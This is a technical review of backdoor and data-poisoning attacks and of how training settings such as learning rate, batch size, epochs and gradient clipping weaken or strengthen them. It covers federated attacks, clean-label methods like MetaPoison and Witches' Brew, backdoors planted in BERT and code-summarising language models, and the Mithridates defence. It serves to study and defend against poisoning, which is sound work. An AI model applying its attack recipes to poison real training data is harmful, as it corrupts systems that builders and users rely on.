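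FCBA doesn't fit the pattern for batch size because its enlarged updates sometimes destroyed the model. When honest clients used large batches and malicious clients used small ones, clean accuracy could fall to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, and the backdoor failed too. Using smaller batches for honest clients prevented this and raised clean accuracy by up to 71 points.

Raising the learning rate also weakened FCBA in two larger networks, MobileNetV2 (by 39.9 points) and VGG17 (by 44.4), and on Tiny-ImageNet (by 19.5).

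### How long the backdoor lasts

The higher learning rate hardly weakened A3FL during the attack, but it made the backdoor disappear much sooner afterwards. Lachnit and Karame measure how long a backdoor lasts by its 50% lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack until the success rate drops below 50% for good. The higher learning rate cut the longest lifespan by 87% for A3FL, by 97% for DarkFed and to zero for the other two attacks.

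Weight decay had a much larger effect here than during the attack. Raising it shortened the longest lifespan by 96% for A3FL, 100% for DarkFed, 70% for Chameleon and 62% for FCBA. Twenty local epochs cut every attack's lifespan by more than 91%, and the smaller batches cut it by more than 70%. At a learning rate of 0.05, FCBA's backdoor lasted longer in VGG17 than in ResNet20, as one would expect given that VGG17 has about 74 times as many parameters, but at 0.5 its lifespan in VGG17 was zero.

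These effects were mostly absent for IBA, an attack that trains a second network to generate a different trigger for each input. Such triggers can fool a classifier even without a backdoor. The higher learning rate lowered IBA's peak success by only 7.6 points. At every honest learning rate tested, some malicious learning rate kept success above 50% for all 4,000 later rounds. Weight decay made no consistent difference.

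Lachnit and Karame also tested a basic attack that only changes labels, the closest equivalent to the dealer's stickered photographs. Its peak success fell by 13.2 points with a higher learning rate, 36.2 points with smaller batches and 70.7 points with more local epochs. The attacker could still choose how the malicious clients trained.

### Earlier papers and their settings

These effects make published attack results hard to compare. Lachnit and Karame surveyed 15 papers on federated backdoors from leading conferences and found little consistency in the settings. Honest clients nearly always used a momentum of 0.9 and two local epochs, but their highest learning rates ranged from 0.001 to about 0.2 and their batch sizes from 32 to 128. Lachnit and Karame call these choices ad hoc. Malicious clients trained for one to 15 local epochs.

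In the original A3FL experiments, the honest clients' learning rate dropped abruptly to 0.002 just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame reran the attack with a constant rate of 0.02 and changed nothing else, backdoor success after the attack fell by about 42% and the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79%. Clean accuracy also fell, by up to 9.7%.

They then fitted a linear regression to their results, with the five honest settings as predictors. The learning rate and the number of local epochs had statistically significant effects on success during the attack. Those two settings, batch size and weight decay all had significant effects on success after the attack and on lifespan. Momentum was never significant, although it had lowered every attack's peak, and they left it out of the later tuning.

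The regression explains less than 20% of the variation in each outcome, with an R² of 0.19 for success during the attack, 0.16 for success afterwards and 0.17 for lifespan. Lachnit and Karame call this a moderate fit. Some of the unexplained variation must come from differences between the attacks and from the malicious settings, neither of which was a predictor. A straight line also can't fit values that level off at a maximum. The regression supports the direction of the effects, but it would poorly predict how much a particular setting weakens a particular attack.

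### Attackers who retune

A builder has to fix the honest settings before knowing which attack will come. Drawing them at random for each client doesn't solve this, since training then failed in four of six tests. Because an attacker can wait and respond to the builder's choice, Lachnit and Karame considered two kinds of adaptive attacker. A greedy attacker picks the best malicious value for each hyperparameter separately, and a "stochastic" one searches over all of them jointly. Each came in a version that tries to keep the loss of clean accuracy within five points, to avoid attention, and a version without that limit.

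They compared 24 combinations of honest settings and recommend a learning rate of 0.15, a momentum of 0.9, a weight decay of 0.0005, ten local epochs and a batch size of 32. The next table compares each attack under its original settings with the same attack under the recommended ones. The results for the recommended settings use the stronger, joint-search attacker with no limit on accuracy loss. There is no other defence, and the attack lasts 100 rounds.

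| Attack | Backdoor success, original | Backdoor success, recommended | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 95.6% | 85.3% | 86.9% | 79.8% |
| Chameleon | 72.3% | 12.3% | 88.9% | 84.7% |
| DarkFed | 22.4% | 16.7% | 84.2% | 84.3% |
| FCBA | 52.6% | 3.4% | 63.3% | 11.6% |

Chameleon is the clear success. Against A3FL, the attacker still got the desired label on 85% of triggered pictures while the attack lasted, though the backdoor then faded within 14 rounds, compared with at least 1,000 under the original settings. (The paper's introduction gives a larger fall for A3FL, of 20.9 points. That figure appears to describe the attacker who protects clean accuracy.)

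The FCBA result is not a successful defence, because the classifier's accuracy was close to chance during the attack. Lachnit and Karame argue that no rational backdoor attacker would degrade a model this much, since a broken model attracts suspicion. But an attacker who only wanted to disable the classifier would have succeeded. The paper's average improvement of 31 points includes FCBA and falls to about 25 without it.

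The settings can also be combined with a defence on the server. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously alike, worked well with them, cutting A3FL's success from 95.0% to 72.8% with no loss of clean accuracy. Other combinations did worse than the same defences in the original set-up. With Krum, which keeps only the single update closest to its neighbours, A3FL's success rose from 15.7% to 57.4%. The attacker had adapted in the new test but not in the original one, so the rise may reflect weak testing of Krum in earlier work more than the effect of the recommended settings.

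Lachnit and Karame's settings would more than triple the local training for a client that took part in every round. The network reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247, but each round had ten local epochs instead of two, so the client would make 1,640 passes through its data instead of 494. They say that their settings add no computation overall, because training takes fewer rounds, but the extra passes would add substantial work for a seller's phone.

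### One learning rate for everyone

When the marketplace trains on its own machines (central training), the dealer has no say in the settings, and one learning rate applies to every picture, stickered or not. If a share p of the pictures is poisoned, each step is on average

−η[(1 − p)g_clean + p·g_poison],

where the two g's are the average gradients. Doubling η doubles both contributions. In the one-parameter model, giving both groups the same settings makes b equal to m, and θ settles at α whatever the learning rate.

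Federated and central training also differ in when the model sees the poison. The federated attacks began late and then stopped, leaving thousands of rounds of honest training to erase the backdoor. In central training, the poison stays in the dataset until the last epoch. More epochs mean more passes over poisoned and honest pictures alike, so the advice from federated learning could be harmful here. A high learning rate might still help by acting as a regulariser, but only experiments on centrally trained models can establish that.

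### Early stopping and the order of learning

Early stopping ends training when accuracy on the validation set stops improving. It is a sensible precaution against random label errors because a network tends to learn the patterns that most examples share before it memorises the exceptions. *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (2023) traces this to the gradients. In one experiment, the combined gradient of the clean examples was initially about 1.5 times as large as that of the mislabelled ones, in line with the ratio of clean to mislabelled examples. The two gradients became about equal in size at or before the best stopping point, and the network started to fit the wrong labels only after that point.

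Networks usually learn a backdoor before they learn the clean data. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked the training loss under nine attacks. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on backdoored examples than on clean ones during the first few epochs, and it fell fastest for the strongest attacks. A sticker that always looks the same is easier to learn than the difference between a rifle and a garden tool. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that poisoned examples have larger gradients than clean ones, especially early in training. Their gradients also point in more similar directions, probably because they all push the network towards the same class. In some exceptions, the network learned BadNets patches more slowly than the clean data, but the backdoor still worked in the end.

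A model has already learned a typical backdoor by the time its validation accuracy levels off. Stopping training earlier would lower accuracy on ordinary pictures and might not remove the backdoor.

Training length matters more when there is very little poison. In *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), researchers fine-tuned three language models to describe Java code and planted a backdoor by changing only the training data. With 5% poison, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time after one epoch. With 0.05% or 0.1% poison (five or ten examples out of 10,000), the attack was significantly weaker in the first three epochs than in epochs four to ten. In Cinà and colleagues' ResNet-18, extra epochs likewise helped the backdoor more at 5% poison than at 15%.

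Longer training can also eventually weaken a backdoor. With five poisoned examples and a fixed trigger, the backdoor's success rate in one of the code models fell from over 90% at epoch four to about 25% at epoch ten. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised the five examples whole and no longer recognised the trigger in new code. A builder could hardly rely on this, because the effect depends on how many poisoned examples there are.

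### Batch size with only the data poisoned

The same code experiments tested batch sizes from 1 to 32. With 0.1% poison, the attack's average success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at 32. In the federated experiments, by contrast, small honest batches hurt the attacker.

The number of steps can explain both results. In federated learning, smaller honest batches give the honest clients more steps while the attacker's number stays the same. In central training, smaller batches mean more steps for clean and poisoned examples alike. Ten epochs over 10,000 examples take 100,000 steps at a batch size of 1, but about 3,100 at 32. Training usually averages the loss over the batch, so a poisoned example in a batch of 32 also counts for only 1/32 of the step.

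It is therefore unclear whether large batches made the backdoor harder to learn or simply trained the models less. One of the three models, PLBART, clearly trained too little, as its summary quality score fell from about 18 to 2.7 at a batch size of 32. The other two stayed above 17, compared with about 19 in normal training, so they had still learned the main task. Perhaps a model needs more steps to learn a backdoor from ten poisoned examples than to learn a task from thousands of examples. Builders who use larger batches often raise the learning rate to compensate, which might bring the backdoor back, but these experiments didn't vary the learning rate. The researchers recommend larger batches as a simple precaution, but that advice is untested for an image classifier with 1% of its training data poisoned.

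### What is known about the learning rate

A short search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varies the learning rate of a centrally trained classifier when the attacker controls only the data. Large comparisons of backdoor attacks tend to fix the learning rate. *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of triggers, trained every network for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, with a batch size that depended on what fitted into the graphics card's memory. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of how easily defenders can spot backdoors, also used one training recipe throughout and chose batch sizes partly to fit memory.

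Several neighbouring results bear on the question, and they disagree:

- In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers continued the training of a language model on poisoned batches at different learning rates. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches each time, though results were noisier at a larger rate.
- *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) reports that a higher learning rate made a backdoor more successful and that batch size mattered little. Its setting is vertical federated learning, where participants hold different features of the same examples, and its attack uses no trigger.
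- *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) finds that high rates make networks rely less on features that merely happen to accompany a label. A trigger resembles such a feature, but the study concerns accidental correlations and not an attacker's.

The evidence is clearer when a builder downloads a model that already contains a backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean data, which resembles the federated experiments after the attack has ended. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), researchers fine-tuned backdoored copies of the language model BERT. Every backdoor survived at a learning rate of 0.00002. At 0.00007, two older kinds of backdoor worked less than half the time. A new kind, designed to be hard to erase, lasted until the rate was too high for fine-tuning to work properly. *Red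 Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) also reports that backdoor success falls sharply as the fine-tuning rate rises, but warns that high rates may reduce accuracy on clean data.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A learning rate scales every example's gradient equally. Gradient clipping scales down only the large ones, and poisoned examples often produce large gradients because they contradict what the model has learned from the rest. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested this with DP-SGD, an algorithm designed to stop models from leaking private training data. For a batch of B examples with gradients gᵢ, each step is

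w ← w − (η/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise].

The clipping norm C is the greatest length a single gradient may have. The noise has a standard deviation of σC for each parameter, where σ is the noise multiplier. Both C and σ are hyperparameters.

Suppose a batch of 100 pictures contains one of the dealer's. Its gradient has length 10, and the other 99 gradients each have length 0.5 and point in the same direction as one another. The dealer's picture supplies 10/59.5, or 17%, of the total length. Clipping with C = 1 lowers its share to 1/50.5, or 2%. If ten of the 100 pictures are the dealer's, clipping lowers their combined share from 69% to 18%, which may still be enough for the attack to work.

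Hong and colleagues found this weakness in their experiments on targeted attacks. They trained each model on clean data, then trained it further with poison added. For logistic regression on shopping records, a clipping norm of 0.1 cut the success rate of attacks with a single poisoned example from 47% to 9%. Attackers who could use several examples still succeeded at least 94% of the time, though they needed 5.4 examples on average instead of 1.1. Adding noise with σ = 0.4 reduced their success rate to 7% and raised the average number of examples needed to 27.5, but the classifier lost 75% of its accuracy.

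The loss of accuracy also depended on the task. A small network for Fashion-MNIST lost only 4% of its accuracy at a clipping norm that reduced single-example attacks to about 1% success. On CIFAR-10, clipping reduced attack success from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. Adding moderate noise gave nearly the same protection with a 15% loss.

Against indiscriminate attacks, the results depended on how the attacker made the poison. Hong and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell dresses from coats and added poisoned examples equal to 40% of the clean data. When the poison was examples with randomly flipped labels, clipping reduced the loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%, and noise gave no further benefit. A stronger attack, whose poison was almost entirely copies of a single coat picture, reduced accuracy by 17.8% without clipping and by 21.7% with a clipping norm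 of 2. Thousands of identical examples produce identical gradients, so limiting each one separately does little. Hong and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic, and a filter for duplicates would catch it.

They didn't test the defence against backdoors with triggers. *HaS-Nets* (2020) tested it on Fashion-MNIST, with a clipping norm of 4 and slight noise. Conventional backdoors succeeded only 10–20% of the time. A variant with weakened labels succeeded 63% of the time, because weakened labels produce smaller gradients, which clipping doesn't change. In a further test on a convolutional network, the conventional backdoor did better than the variant, because the noise obscured the variant's small gradients. The right clipping norm (C) and noise level (σ) therefore depend on the attack, which the builder doesn't know.

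An attacker who knows the training settings can adapt the attack to them. *Witches' Brew* (2020) describes a targeted attack that alters training images so that their gradients imitate the gradient the attacker wants. Clipping gradients and adding noise to them was a defence against this attack, but an attacker who knew the noise level could counter this defence well by applying the same clipping and noise while crafting the images.

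## Do poisoned data keep working when the victim trains with other settings?

The dealer's stickered photographs take no computation, but in a clean-label attack the attacker has to compute which small alterations to correctly labelled pictures will mislead the victim's model. The attacker doesn't have that model, so they train a stand-in, called a surrogate, and compute the poison against it. If the victim trains with a different architecture, learning rate or number of epochs, the poison may not work.

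Feature collision is an early clean-label attack on neural networks. A network turns each picture into a list of internal numbers (features), and its last layer uses them to pick a label. The attacker alters a picture of a garden tool until its features match those of a weapon they want the network to allow. If the last layer labels the altered picture "allowed", it must label the weapon "allowed" too.

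Suppose pictures have two pixels and the surrogate computes one feature, the sum of the two. The weapon is (1, 3), so its feature is 4. The attacker changes a garden tool from (2, 0) to (3, 1), which also gives 4. But if the victim's network adds three times the second pixel to the first, the altered tool has a feature of 6 and the weapon 10, so the last layer can tell them apart. The attacker would have to match the weapon's feature in both networks, and the only two-pixel picture that does so is the weapon itself. Real pictures have thousands of pixels, so an attacker can often find alterations that work on several networks.

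### Four attacks outside their original settings

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested how much published attacks depend on such details. They studied feature collision and three others:

- Convex polytope computes several poisoned pictures so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. If the last layer gives all of them the same label, it will give the target that label too.
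- The clean-label backdoor makes pictures hard to recognise by their ordinary features and then adds a trigger, so that the network relies on the trigger.
- The hidden-trigger backdoor gives pictures the features of a triggered picture, so the trigger itself never appears in the training data.

They first recreated each attack's original set-up on CIFAR-10 and then changed one part at a time, usually with 100 trials per result. The changes included adding data augmentation, which randomly shifts and flips pictures during training, and switching the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Feature collision and convex polytope had been tested only with Adam, which adapts the step length for each parameter, while most people building image networks used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has one learning rate for all parameters.

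| Set-up | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Augmentation and SGD | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (as original) | 80% | 18% |
| Pre-training on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Poison from a different architecture | 4% | 16% | 86% (as original) | 2% |

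(For convex polytope with augmentation and SGD, the paper's main text gives 19% and its appendix 12%.)

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that SGD makes models much harder to poison, but their figures support this only for the convex polytope attack. With augmentation, that attack succeeded 37% of the time under Adam and 12% under SGD. Feature collision succeeded 42% of the time under Adam and 51% under SGD, so the optimiser can't explain why its success rate fell from 92%. The fall probably came from augmentation together with a standard rescaling of the pixel values, which they introduced at the same time.

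Some settings weaken an attack even when the attacker knows them. In the ResNet-18 row, the attacker seems to have computed the poison on ResNet-18 too, since otherwise the last row would repeat that experiment for feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor. If so, the hidden-trigger backdoor fell from 69% to 18% because ResNet-18 is harder to attack this way, and from 18% to 2% because the attacker used the wrong surrogate. Feature collision failed on ResNet-18 in both rows.

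The size of the training set also mattered. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoning fraction at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000. Convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. Judging an attack's strength therefore requires knowing the size of the dataset as well as the poisoning fraction.

They proposed a standard benchmark to make results comparable. When they trained three common architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data poisoned, none of the four attacks succeeded more than 3% of the time on average. Zhao and colleagues were still calling for standardised benchmarks in 2025.

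### Averaging over many training runs

An attacker who doesn't know how the victim will train can compute poison that works across many simulated runs. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, did this for a targeted attack:

1. Train 24 surrogates to different stages, from a network that has just started to one near the end of its training.
2. From each one, simulate two more training steps on data that include the poison. Then measure the loss on the target picture, scored against the attacker's label.
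3. Average the 24 losses and shift the poisoned pixels in the direction that lowers the average.
4. Train every surrogate for another epoch on clean data. Restart any that has finished, with new random parameters.

They repeated steps 2 to 4 sixty times. If θ′ₘ stands for the parameters of surrogate m after its two simulated steps, the update to the poisoned pictures X is

X ← X − β · ∇_X (1/24) Σ L_adv(θ′ₘ),

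where L_adv is the loss on the target and β the step size. The average stops the poison from fitting one network at one moment. Poison from a single surrogate was ineffective against newly trained victims. Restarting the surrogates helped less, raising success from 51% to 60%.

Huang and colleagues computed poison on a six-layer network with a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 125 and no regularisation or augmentation. They altered 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and trained victim models with other learning rates, batch sizes and regularisers, and with augmentation. Large changes in learning rate or batch size weakened the attack somewhat, as did augmentation, but none of these changes stopped it.

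When the victim trained a different architecture, poison computed on ResNet20 still succeeded more than 70% of the time, but poison computed on VGG13 succeeded much less often on ResNet20. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, a rescaling of values between layers that may keep the poison from fitting one network too closely. An attacker can test several surrogates and use the best.

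The attacker also can't control which of the poisoned pictures end up in the training set, but this may not matter much. When Huang and colleagues computed 5,000 poisoned pictures and used a random 500, the attack worked better than with 500 computed as a set, though they tested this on only one target.

### One surrogate with simulated augmentation

Using 24 surrogates takes a lot of computation. *Witches' Brew*, by an overlapping team, estimates that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days on one graphics card to poison ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs. Its own method takes less than four hours. It uses a single trained network and minimises

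1 − cos(g_target, Σ g_poison),

where g_target is the gradient that would teach the network the attacker's label for the target, and the sum adds up the gradients of the poisoned pictures. When the two point the same way, every training step on the poison also moves the network towards the attacker's label.

The researchers computed this alignment for one set of parameters, but the victim's parameters change throughout training. The average alignment still stayed positive until the end of the poisoned run they tracked, while it became negative in a clean run.

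Augmentation seriously weakened the attack until the attacker simulated it. With 1% poison on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded every time if the victim didn't augment the pictures, but only 32.5% of the time if the victim did. When the attacker applied random shifts, crops and flips to the poisoned pictures while computing the alterations, success against augmentation rose to 91%. The attacker also ran the search for alterations eight times from random starting points and kept the best-aligned result, which guards against an unlucky search but doesn't prepare the poison for other settings.

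Other architectures required a mixture of surrogates. The next table gives success rates on the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which limits each pixel's change to 8 out of 255.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two networks of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

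Adding more copies of ResNet-18 to the surrogates didn't help against VGG11, because the copies differ only in their starting parameters. Adding VGG11 itself did help. This shows that an attacker can cover a list of candidate architectures, but the mixed group contained all three victim architectures, so it wasn't tested on an architecture missing from the list.

Both teams also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier on uploaded data without revealing its architecture or settings. The hidden settings made the attacks much less reliable but didn't prevent them. With 0.5% poison in CIFAR-10, MetaPoison succeeded more than 15% of the time. In the *Witches' Brew* test on ImageNet, with 0.1% poison and a single target, the attacker's label was the model's top guess in one of five runs and among its top five guesses in all of them. That test allowed pixel changes of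 up to 32, which are easier to see.

### Computing poison through a full training run

MetaPoison simulates training two steps ahead, and *Witches' Brew* doesn't simulate training steps at all. An exact calculation would follow the effect of each poisoned pixel through the whole training run. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did this for small models by storing the parameters from every step, which takes too much memory for large models.

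Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, reduced the memory needed with an algorithm called REPLAY. It saves the training state at a few points and recovers any state in between by rerunning training from the nearest earlier saved state. If it splits a run of T steps into k segments, and each segment into k again until single steps remain, it stores about k·log_k(T) states and uses as much computation as 1 + log_k(T) training runs. For 1,024 steps and k = 2, that is about 20 stored states and 11 runs. With k = 32, it is about 64 states and three runs.

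Exact gradients were of little use with ordinary training, because a small change in the data could change their direction completely. Engstrom and colleagues therefore adjusted the training procedure until its result varied more smoothly with the data. Batch size, network width, the position of batch normalisation and the scale of the network's output all affected this smoothness.

An indiscriminate attack on CIFAR-10 using this method altered 1,000 of 40,000 training pictures (2.5%) and lowered test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. Under the same limits, the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point. The limits were loose, since the attacker could change both pictures and labels as long as the pixel values and labels were valid. A person checking the pictures might well notice the alterations.

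Engstrom and colleagues trained a new network after every update to the poison, with random starting parameters and reshuffled data, so the damage didn't depend on one particular run. But all these networks used the smoothed training procedure, which a victim would have no reason to choose, so the researchers also tested the finished poison with the standard version. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a loss of 10.2 points, compared with 14.4 under the smoothed procedure.

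A builder therefore can't rely on hard-to-differentiate training for protection, because an attacker can compute the poison on a smoother version and keep about 70% of the damage. It is less clear whether the poison would still work after larger changes to the training. The comparison covers one standard procedure closely related to the smoothed one, and doesn't separately vary the learning rate, the number of epochs or the augmentation.

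### How to read a success or a failure

An attack's failure under one setting is only weak evidence that the setting is safe. If the *Witches' Brew* experiments had stopped at 32.5%, augmentation would have looked like a good defence. To test a setting fairly, the experimenter has to recompute the poison for it, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did when their attacker accounted for the retuning of λ.

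A successful attack can be just as misleading. Feature collision's 92% came from an AlexNet variant trained without augmentation, which had a clean accuracy of 74%. A ResNet-18 trained with augmentation reached 95% clean accuracy, so choosing by validation accuracy would have led the builder away from the vulnerable AlexNet. In Cinà and colleagues' comparison of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, however, choosing by accuracy led toward the more vulnerable model. The ad hoc settings in studies of federated learning can also make attack results misleading.

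### Does it help to keep the settings secret?

Keeping the victim's network secret can weaken an attack considerably. In the benchmark's tests of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope, a later relative of convex polytope, succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's pre-trained network and 8.5% of the time on two architectures the attacker hadn't seen. Keeping an architecture private has almost no downside for the marketplace, so its engineers may as well do it.

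However, an attacker can prepare for the few settings that builders are likely to use. Most image classifiers use one of a few well-known architectures with standard augmentation. In a test by Schwarzschild and colleagues with 10% poison, computing feature collision on several architectures raised its success on unfamiliar networks from 17% to 69%, but lowered it from 93% to 79% on the network the attacker knew. Hiding the random starting parameters or the order of the batches adds little protection, because MetaPoison and *Witches' Brew* are already designed for attackers who don't know them.

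Secrecy also does nothing against the yellow sticker, because the dealer can upload the same photographs without knowing any of the marketplace's settings.

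## Can a hyperparameter search look for resistance as well as accuracy?

The marketplace's engineers can't measure how well the yellow sticker works, because they don't know it exists. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of defences, describes the same obstacle for builders who tune a defence. They can't observe the attack's success rate, so tuning can only protect accuracy on ordinary inputs.

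Engineers can, however, plant a backdoor of their own and measure whether models learn it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) built a hyperparameter search on this idea in *Mithridates*. The engineer adds an artificial backdoor to a copy of the training data, trains models on the copy under many settings, and looks for settings that give high clean accuracy but leave the backdoor unlearned. The engineer then trains the final model on the original data with those settings.

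Many other defences change the training procedure. One needs an ensemble of 1,000 models, and another makes training 3 to 12 times slower. Mithridates changes only the hyperparameters and, during the search, the data, so it also works with a commercial training service whose code the builder can't edit.

(The published version, Bagdasarian and Shmatikov's *Mithridates* (2024), appeared at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, with a new spelling of the first author's name. The numbers below come from the 2023 version.)

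### The resistance point

With enough poison, most models learn a backdoor almost perfectly, so it is hard to tell which settings are safer from success rates at a high poisoning fraction. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead compare how much poison it takes to backdoor each configuration. They train the same configuration on copies of the data with more and more poison and plot the backdoor success rate against the poisoning fraction. The resistance point is the poisoning fraction at which this curve is halfway between its lowest and highest values.

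Suppose the marketplace's classifier gives the planted label to 2% of triggered pictures with no poison and to 98% with a lot of it. The halfway point between these rates is 50%. If the success rate is 10% with eight poisoned pictures, 50% with 16 and 90% with 32, the resistance point is 16 pictures, or 0.02% of the 80,000.

(The paper's main definition is the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper. The halfway point is more practical, because the inflection point can move when the poisoning fraction is on a logarithmic scale.)

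At the resistance point, the backdoor already works about half the time, so the point isn't a safety threshold. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a model that misbehaves only occasionally can be harmful. In the example, half as much poison still lets through one in ten weapons with the trigger.

### Why the planted trigger is large

The engineers have to choose a trigger without knowing the attacker's, so they need one that is easier to learn than any a real attacker would use. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use a random pattern that covers 5% of the input and is always paired with the same label. In a CIFAR-10 image, the pattern overwrites about 154 consecutive numbers out of 3,072. In text, it is a long run of a token that never appears in the language model's other inputs. With the same configuration, a model should need more poison to learn a smaller or subtler backdoor than to learn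 this one.

The nine-pixel sticker needed 1% poison in the linear classifier at λ = 0.09. By the same formula, a 154-pixel trigger would need only about 0.06%.

A trigger covering more than 5% of the input would need even less poison. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call such backdoors pointless, because an attacker who can cover that much of the input doesn't need to poison anything. Adversarial patches, patterns designed to fool an unpoisoned model, cover 2–10% of a picture.

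This argument is weaker for the marketplace. An attacker has to compute an adversarial patch against the victim's model or a similar one, but almost any fixed pattern can serve as a backdoor trigger. A dealer without the skill to compute a patch could cover a tenth of every photograph with a coloured banner. The planted backdoor therefore gives an estimated lower bound only for triggers of limited size, and even among those, a random pattern may not be the easiest to learn.

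### The four stages

1. **Ordinary search.** The engineer looks for settings with high validation accuracy, without planting anything. Someone who already has good settings can skip this stage.
2. **First audit.** The engineer keeps those settings, plants the backdoor at increasing fractions and finds the resistance point. In the experiments, the fractions ran from 0.001% to 1%.
3. **Search with two objectives.** The engineer plants the backdoor at one fixed fraction and trains models with many different settings. Each model gets two scores: its accuracy on ordinary validation inputs, and its backdoor success rate on copies of those inputs that all carry the planted trigger.
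4. **Second audit.** The engineer finds the resistance point of the chosen settings, this time on test inputs, and compares resistance and accuracy with the original settings.

The fixed fraction in the third stage is twice the resistance point from the first audit. A fraction below the resistance point would leave the search little to improve, because the original settings would already do well. If the fraction were far above that point, only settings that ruin accuracy would keep the model from learning the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the first audit found a resistance point of 0.006%, or three pictures out of 50,000, so the search used six poisoned pictures. The factor of two is a convention, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that the search could also tune it.

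The dealer's pictures may already be in the data when the engineers plant their own. This shouldn't distort the audit, because a model can learn several backdoors at once, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw no interference between different triggers. As a precaution, the two researchers first test whether a model trained without the planted examples already responds to the pattern, and generate a new pattern if it does. Poisoned validation labels can still distort the accuracy score.

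The researchers trained about 500 models for each dataset, including 99 in the ordinary search and 360 in the search with two objectives. A CIFAR-10 model took 8–10 minutes, so 500 would take less than ten hours on the nine graphics cards available. An ImageNet model took 170 minutes, so 500 would have taken almost a week, but the researchers shortened this by stopping unpromising runs early. A builder who retrains regularly can reuse the resistance point and skip the first stage.

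### Choosing between three configurations

One hyperparameter configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and resistance, and better on one of them. The configurations that no other dominates form the Pareto frontier. A builder choosing among these can improve one objective only by giving up some of the other.

Suppose the marketplace's search produces three configurations, A, B and C, with the invented numbers below. All three are on the frontier. A fourth with 93% accuracy and a 40% backdoor success rate would not be, because B has higher accuracy and a lower backdoor success rate.

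To choose between them, the engineers decide how many points of accuracy, Δ, they would give up for a reduction of Δ\* points in backdoor success. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov convert this into a weight, α = Δ\*/(Δ + Δ\*), and pick the configuration with the highest value of

α · (clean accuracy) − (1 − α) · (planted backdoor success).

Dividing by α leaves the ranking unchanged and gives a simpler score: clean accuracy − (Δ/Δ\*) · backdoor success. The last three columns show this score for engineers who would give up 1, 10 or 30 points of accuracy to reduce backdoor success by 100 points.

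| Configuration (invented) | Clean accuracy | Planted backdoor success | Score at 1 | Score at 10 | Score at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 90% | **95.1** | 87.0 | 69.0 |
| B | 94% | 20% | 93.8 | **92.0** | 88.0 |
| C | 90% | 5% | 89.95 | 89.5 | **88.5** |

B wins at any exchange rate between about 3 and 27, so the engineers only need a rough idea of what they would accept.

A weighted score can miss a reasonable compromise, though. If B had 92% accuracy and 60% backdoor success, it would still be on the frontier, but A or C would score higher whatever the weights. A search that returns the whole frontier avoids this problem, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used one for their experiments.

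### What the search gained

The experiments covered four image datasets and one text dataset. For CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell whether the person is smiling. For RTE, the text dataset, it was to tell whether the second of two pieces of text follows from the first. The main image model was ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, and the text model was BERT, with 109 million. The example counts in the table were calculated from the percentages and the training set sizes.

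| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Resistance point | Poisoned examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 21 → 72 | 3.4× |
| CelebA | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 50 → 197 | 3.9× |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 3 → 16 | 5.3× |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 51 → 128 | 2.5× |
| RTE | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 10 → 39 | 3.9× |

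(The paper's text gives 0.27% as the starting point for Fashion-MNIST, which would turn the gain into a loss. Two of its tables give 0.035%, which is probably correct.)

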